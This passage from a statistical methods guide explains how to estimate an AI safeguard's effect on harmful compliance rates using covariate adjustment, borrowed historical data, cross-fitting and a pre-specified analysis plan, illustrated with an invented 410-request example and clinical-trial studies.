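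It is usually better to estimate the weight from the new results. The evaluator uses the old slopes to compute one predicted score per request, then estimates the weight on that score by regression. With 410 requests and the right old slopes, the estimated weight would typically be within about 8% of its ideal value, which loses less than 1% of the possible reduction. If the predictions are useless, the weight will be near zero. If they are exactly backwards, the weight will be negative and the evaluator will still get the full reduction.

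Arbour and colleagues compared using a model's predictions at full weight with letting a regression choose the weight. They used two survey experiments, each with 600 people, on whether opt-in or opt-out framing changes choices about organ donation and green energy. GPT-5.4 predicted each person's answer from a detailed profile. Using the predictions at full weight raised the variance by 36% for organ donation and 8% for green energy. When a regression chose the weight, the variance fell by 2% and 14%, respectively. Full weight (b = 1) lowers the variance only if the slope that minimizes it is above one half.

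A simulation by Ma and colleagues, with 500 participants, four strata and 30 covariates, shows the same pattern with predictions learned within the trial. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated effect under stratified block randomization. The standard deviation was 11.7 without predictions.

| Source of the predictions | Full weight | Weights chosen to balance the predictions |
|---|---|---|
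| Random forest | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Neural network | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| Linear regression | 25.1 | 4.5 |

At full weight, the neural network and the linear regression made the estimate worse than no adjustment, but with suitable weights both improved it. The outcomes in this simulation were continuous and easy to predict, so the gains would be much smaller with yes-or-no scores.

The transfer method's penalized correction can adjust one slope without changing the others, which a single weight can't do, but the change must be estimated from about 100 requests per cell.

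If even that looks unreliable, the evaluator can use the stratified difference instead. It requires no slopes and no similar earlier round, but it needs 580 items. An evaluator who has collected only 410 can't make up for the missing 170 by changing the analysis.

### Why the interval can become too narrow

Inaccurate old slopes don't normally make the interval misleading. The evaluator fixed them before seeing the new scores, so if they predict those scores badly, the residuals on the new items are large and the standard error rises. This is why intervals computed with uncorrected old slopes kept their coverage in Gu and colleagues' simulations, even when the slopes reduced precision.

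The correction is more vulnerable because the evaluator fits it to the same scores that it then adjusts. Suppose an evaluator uses ordinary regression to fit 20 slopes in each cell of 100 requests. The regression fits some of the chance variation in those scores, so it underestimates the residual variance by about 21%. Errors in the slopes also raise the true variance of the estimated effect by about 13%. The variance formula's term for unequal effects closes part of the gap between the estimated and true variance, because noisy slopes make the arms look more different than they are. With normally distributed errors and a safeguard that works equally well on every request, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true effect about 92% of the time, compared with about 94% for 10 slopes and about 89% for 50.

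These figures are only a rough guide to the transfer method, because a lasso fits fewer slopes and shrinks them. But they show why small strata and many relevant covariates are a bad combination. Each fitted slope can follow noise more closely in a smaller cell, and the lasso has to fit more slopes if many covariates matter or if many slopes have changed since the old round.

Overfitting can also bias the estimated effect. A few unusual requests can both unbalance an arm and distort the slopes fitted in it. The slope errors are then correlated with the imbalance, so their effects don't average out. This bias is negligible with a handful of covariates. But Gu, Liu and Ma (2025) warn in *Assumption-lean covariate adjustment under covariate adaptive randomization when p = o(n)* that if the analyst assumes nothing about how outcomes depend on the covariates, ordinary regression on many of them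 can produce a bias large enough to defeat the purpose of adjusting.

The most direct remedy is to use fewer covariates. In the invented example, using a single predicted score replaces 100 slopes per cell with one weight.

Cross-fitting also protects the estimate. The evaluator splits the requests into groups, each with items from every cell, and adjusts each group using slopes corrected on the other groups. No request then influences its own prediction, so the residuals are a fair measure of the remaining noise. Arbour and colleagues point out that this step is needed only when the predictions come from a model trained on the experiment's results. Corrected slopes therefore need it, but old slopes used unchanged don't.

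Splitting the data into groups leaves fewer items for each fit. This probably explains the worst result in Ma and colleagues' simulation, where four strata, two arms and two groups left each linear regression with only about 25 to 38 participants for 30 covariates. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to outliers, but doubling the sample to 1,000 participants cut the standard deviation from 25.1 to 2.7, far more than doubling normally would. Using five groups instead of two would leave 80 of every 100 requests for each fit.

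A standard error can also go wrong because its formula assumes that the slopes are right. Gu and colleagues provide a more general version that doesn't require the old and new rounds to be similar. It requires only that the slopes settle on some fixed values as the test grows. In the formula given earlier, the last sum changes to

Σ wₖ [ 2(bₖ₁ − bₖ₀)·(cₖ₁ − cₖ₀) − (bₖ₁ − bₖ₀)ᵀ Sₖ (bₖ₁ − bₖ₀) ]

Here cₖ₁ and cₖ₀ list the covariances between covariates and scores in the two arms of stratum k. The evaluator can compute them from the new results without fitting any slopes. The new sum equals the old one if the slopes are right. Both sums are zero if both arms use the same slopes.

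The change makes little difference in the invented example. Suppose the old role-play slopes in the severe category were 0.30 in the control arm and 0.18 in the treated arm, but the two arms have equal slopes on the new version. The shorter formula then overstates the variance by about 1%. The general formula is still safer because the evaluator doesn't know in advance how much the slopes have changed. However, it doesn't correct for overfitting, because slopes that fit the noise in a small sample have not stabilized.

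### What it takes to bias the effect

Under random assignment, slopes fixed before the round can't bias the effect estimate, however wrong they are. Bias can arise only if something else treats the arms differently or brings in outcomes from outside the experiment.

In the organ donation experiment, the estimated effect stayed at 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.0, when Arbour and colleagues used GPT-5.4's predictions as a covariate. When they instead used the predictions to fill in each person's missing answer under the other framing, the standard error fell to 2.9, but the estimate was badly wrong at −27.8 points.

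Pooling old controls with new ones carries a similar risk and can also make the interval too narrow. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) notes that complete pooling often understates the true variability. With 600 old and 150 new controls in the invented example, the pooled formula gives the control rate a standard error of 1.5 points. If control rates shift between versions with a standard deviation of 4 points, the true standard error is 3.5 points. The remedy is to use the old controls only to predict outcomes, keeping their scores out of the new control arm.

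Old results from the treated arm can be just as misleading. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026), a review of trials that borrow outside data, lists among its assumptions that the treatment is well defined and has only one version. An evaluator breaks this assumption by treating a safeguard as the same after the developer has reworded or retrained it. Suppose the new safeguard does nothing, so the new model version complies with 20% of requests in both arms. The old safeguard held compliance at 14% in 600 requests. Adding those results to 205 new treated requests gives a rate of 15.5%, so the new safeguard appears to cut compliance by 4.5 percentage points. An evaluator who takes only slopes from the old treated arm would lose some precision but would not make this error.

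Grading can bias the estimated effect even when the test uses no old data. If a grader who misses 30% of harmful replies scores only the treated arm, a useless safeguard appears to cut compliance from 20% to 14%. A grader who becomes more lenient between scoring the control arm in March and the treated arm in June creates the same kind of bias. The evaluator should shuffle the replies from both arms together and hide which arm each came from, although the safeguard's wording or style may sometimes reveal it.

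Evaluators can also introduce bias by dropping items after seeing the replies. Suppose 20 of the 100 replies in each arm would be harmful, but a useless safeguard garbles 5 of the harmful replies in the treated arm. Graders cannot score those 5, so the evaluator leaves them out. The treated rate becomes 15/95, or 15.8%, compared with 20% in the control arm. This looks like a 4.2-point improvement even though the model tried to help just as often. To prevent this, the evaluator can decide beforehand how to count unscorable replies and keep every request in its assigned arm. Counting them all as harmful and then all as harmless gives a range, here from no effect to a 5-point reduction.

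More data cannot remove this kind of bias, but the evaluator can calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues describe a tipping-point analysis, in which the evaluator shifts the estimate by an assumed bias and finds the smallest shift that brings zero into the confidence interval. An estimate of −8 points from the 410-item test would have an interval from −13.6 to −2.4, so the tipping point is 2.4 points. A grader would create that much bias by missing about one in six harmful replies in the treated arm and none in the control arm. If the evaluator can't rule that out, the result is fragile even though it is statistically significant.

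### Testing for similarity before borrowing

*Leveraging external controls in clinical trials* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a control arm run at the same time as the treated arm is critical for judging whether borrowing is plausible. An evaluator who wants to borrow because new controls are scarce therefore has few controls for checking whether the rounds are similar enough to do so.

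The test-then-pool method makes the problem visible. In *Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach* (2023), the analyst divides the difference between the new and old control averages by its standard error:

T = (new average − old average) / √(s²/n for the new controls + s²/n for the old controls)

The analyst pools the controls unless T is significant, typically at the 5% or 10% level. Suppose again that the old version complied with 26% of requests, the new one complies with 20%, and the safeguard does nothing. With 600 old and 150 new controls, the safeguard would still look effective in about a quarter of rounds if the analyst tested first at the 5% level, compared with about 40% if the analyst pooled without testing. The paper notes that the threshold for the final test needs adjusting because it uses pooled data in some rounds and new data alone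 in others. But the right adjustment depends on how far apart the true rates are, which the analyst doesn't know.

Similarity tests are even weaker for slopes. Suppose the old role-play slope was 0.30, estimated from 300 requests in one cell, and the new slope is 0.15. The old slope is then exactly twice the right size and no longer helps. A test with 100 new requests in that cell would detect the change only about 28% of the time. If the new slope were 0.10, the old one would do harm, and the test would still miss the change more than half the time. Testing all 100 slopes at the 5% level would also flag about five that had not changed.

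A test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that borrowing is safe. Estimating the weight on a single predicted score is a much better check, because it uses all 410 requests to estimate one number. It can easily distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of 0.5. It also makes an accept-or-reject decision unnecessary, since the estimated weight determines how much to borrow.

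### Choosing and weighting sources

A developer with several earlier rounds must decide which to use. Gu and colleagues leave this problem open, noting that choosing the parts of an outside dataset that match the new one may complicate inference because the choice depends on both datasets. If the developer picks the source that best fits the new scores, the fit may be partly due to chance, and the source's slopes are no longer independent of those scores.

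The risk is greater if the evaluator can see the estimated effect while choosing which old round to use. Suppose six estimates, each adjusted using a different old round, vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. Picking the most favourable one exaggerates the safeguard's effect by about 1.3 points on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

*Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift* selects sources by how well they predict. For each arm, it divides the target data into three parts. It fits a model to two parts, with and without the source, and measures the prediction error on the third. The source passes if adding it raises the average error by no more than two standard deviations of the errors across the three parts. If no source passes, the method fits a lasso to the target data alone. In the experiments where the target had both arms, the method performed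 best or close to it, and its gains were substantial when the target sample was small.

The tolerance is loose when a test is as noisy as the invented example. With 205 requests in the control arm, a source that cancelled the whole benefit of adjustment would raise the average squared error by about 0.04. The tolerance of two standard deviations would be about 0.05, so the source could still pass. The method then corrects the slopes using target data, which should repair some of the damage but brings back the risk of overfitting.

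Yang and colleagues select individual outside controls instead of whole sources. They fit an outcome model to the trial's own controls and calculate how much each outside control would change it. They rank the outside controls from smallest change to largest, form groups of increasing size from the top of the list, and choose the group with the lowest estimated mean squared error (squared bias plus variance). If most outside controls look different from the trial's, the method borrows few and the estimate stays close to the one from the trial alone. To use more outside data, they also subtract the estimated difference between outside and trial outcomes before selecting controls. They report better results than existing methods on simulated and real data.

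With yes-or-no scores, this ranking could favor harmless old replies. If the model predicts a 20% chance of harmful help, a harmless reply misses the prediction by 0.2 and a harmful one by 0.8. Among requests with the same covariates, the harmless replies would therefore disrupt the model less and enter the group first. A group that stopped partway down the list would contain too few harmful replies and understate the control rate. The mean squared error criterion is meant to catch this bias, but it relies on an estimate of the bias from the same small control arm.

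Other methods weight sources instead of accepting or rejecting them. *Residual Importance Weighted Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhao, Zheng and Leng, 2026) proposes weights based on residuals because methods such as Trans-Lasso tend to use all of a source or none of it. The method is for regression in general, not for treatment effects.

Ma and colleagues' weighting has the most useful guarantee for a randomized test, because even poor outside predictions can't increase the variance in large samples. They tried it on an experiment that gave people in Uganda and Malawi subsidized bank accounts and measured their savings, using each country's data to make predictions for the other. The most precise estimates had standard errors 11.2% smaller than those of the stratified difference in Uganda and 6.3% smaller in Malawi.

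Nearly all of that gain came from each country's own records of earlier savings. Adding the other country's predictions to the best local adjustment reduced the standard error by only 0.6% in Uganda and 1.2% in Malawi. In three of Ma and colleagues' six comparisons, the outside predictions slightly increased the standard error, by at most 0.7%. These increases are consistent with the theorem, which applies to large samples. When the numbers of strata and predictors grow, the theorem also requires their product to stay well below the square root of the sample size. The Ugandan analysis used 37 strata and up to three predictors, a product of up to 111, while the square root of its sample size of 2,115 is about 46.

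The invented example meets this requirement easily, because two strata and one predicted score give a product of 2, and the square root of 410 is about 20. With 100 separate covariates instead of one score, the product would be 200, which is far too large.

### A procedure fixed in advance

Most of these protections work only if the evaluator chooses them before seeing the results. In 2026 slides on clinical trials, Roger Lewis attributes bias and irreproducible results to analyses not properly specified beforehand, and identifies the key problem as "Investigators' Goals are Not Random". A developer testing its own safeguard also has an interest in the result.

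The written plan should first name the covariates, all recorded before assignment. An item's own history should take priority over more elaborate predictions. In an experiment on 5,000 users of an online platform, Arbour and colleagues found that adjusting for each user's earlier outcome reduced the variance by 15.5%. Adjusting for a language model's prediction from the user's earlier activity reduced it by 1.3%, and adjusting for both reduced it by 16.4%. In the invented example, the plan could specify one predicted score per request, calculated from that request's earlier results and the old slopes.

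The plan should then list the earlier rounds used to estimate the slopes, with each round's exact model version, safeguard, grader and scoring rules. If the evaluator wants to select among these rounds automatically, the plan should state the selection threshold and require cross-fitting. Nobody should add or remove a round after comparing the arms.

The minimum target sample must be large enough for both a reliable interval and adequate power. For the interval, a reasonable rule is at least ten items in the smallest cell for every slope fitted there, which gave about 94% coverage in the calculation above. For power, the evaluator can plan on 410 requests and reserve a budget for another 170. After the first 410, someone can calculate the residual variance within each cell without comparing the arms, so that the size of the apparent effect doesn't influence the decision to add requests. If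 the predictions have explained less than the planned 30% of the variance, the evaluator adds requests, up to the 580 that the stratified difference needs.

The fallback rule should also not depend on the apparent effect. For example, the plan could make the adjusted estimate the main result unless a cell has too few items, a covariate is missing for many requests, or the old round turns out to have used a different safeguard. In those cases, the stratified difference would be the main result. Without such a rule, an evaluator could compute both and report whichever is significant. In the invented example, this would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7.5%.

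The evaluator should report both the stratified difference and the adjusted estimate with their standard errors, whichever is the main result. In the 410-item test, the standard errors would be about 3.4 points for the stratified difference and 2.8 for the adjusted estimate. Chance imbalances between the arms would typically make the two estimates differ by about 1.9 points, and by more than 3.6 points only 5% of the time. If the gap is much larger than that, the evaluator should check for a coding error, a broken randomization, or a covariate recorded after the safeguard had affected it.
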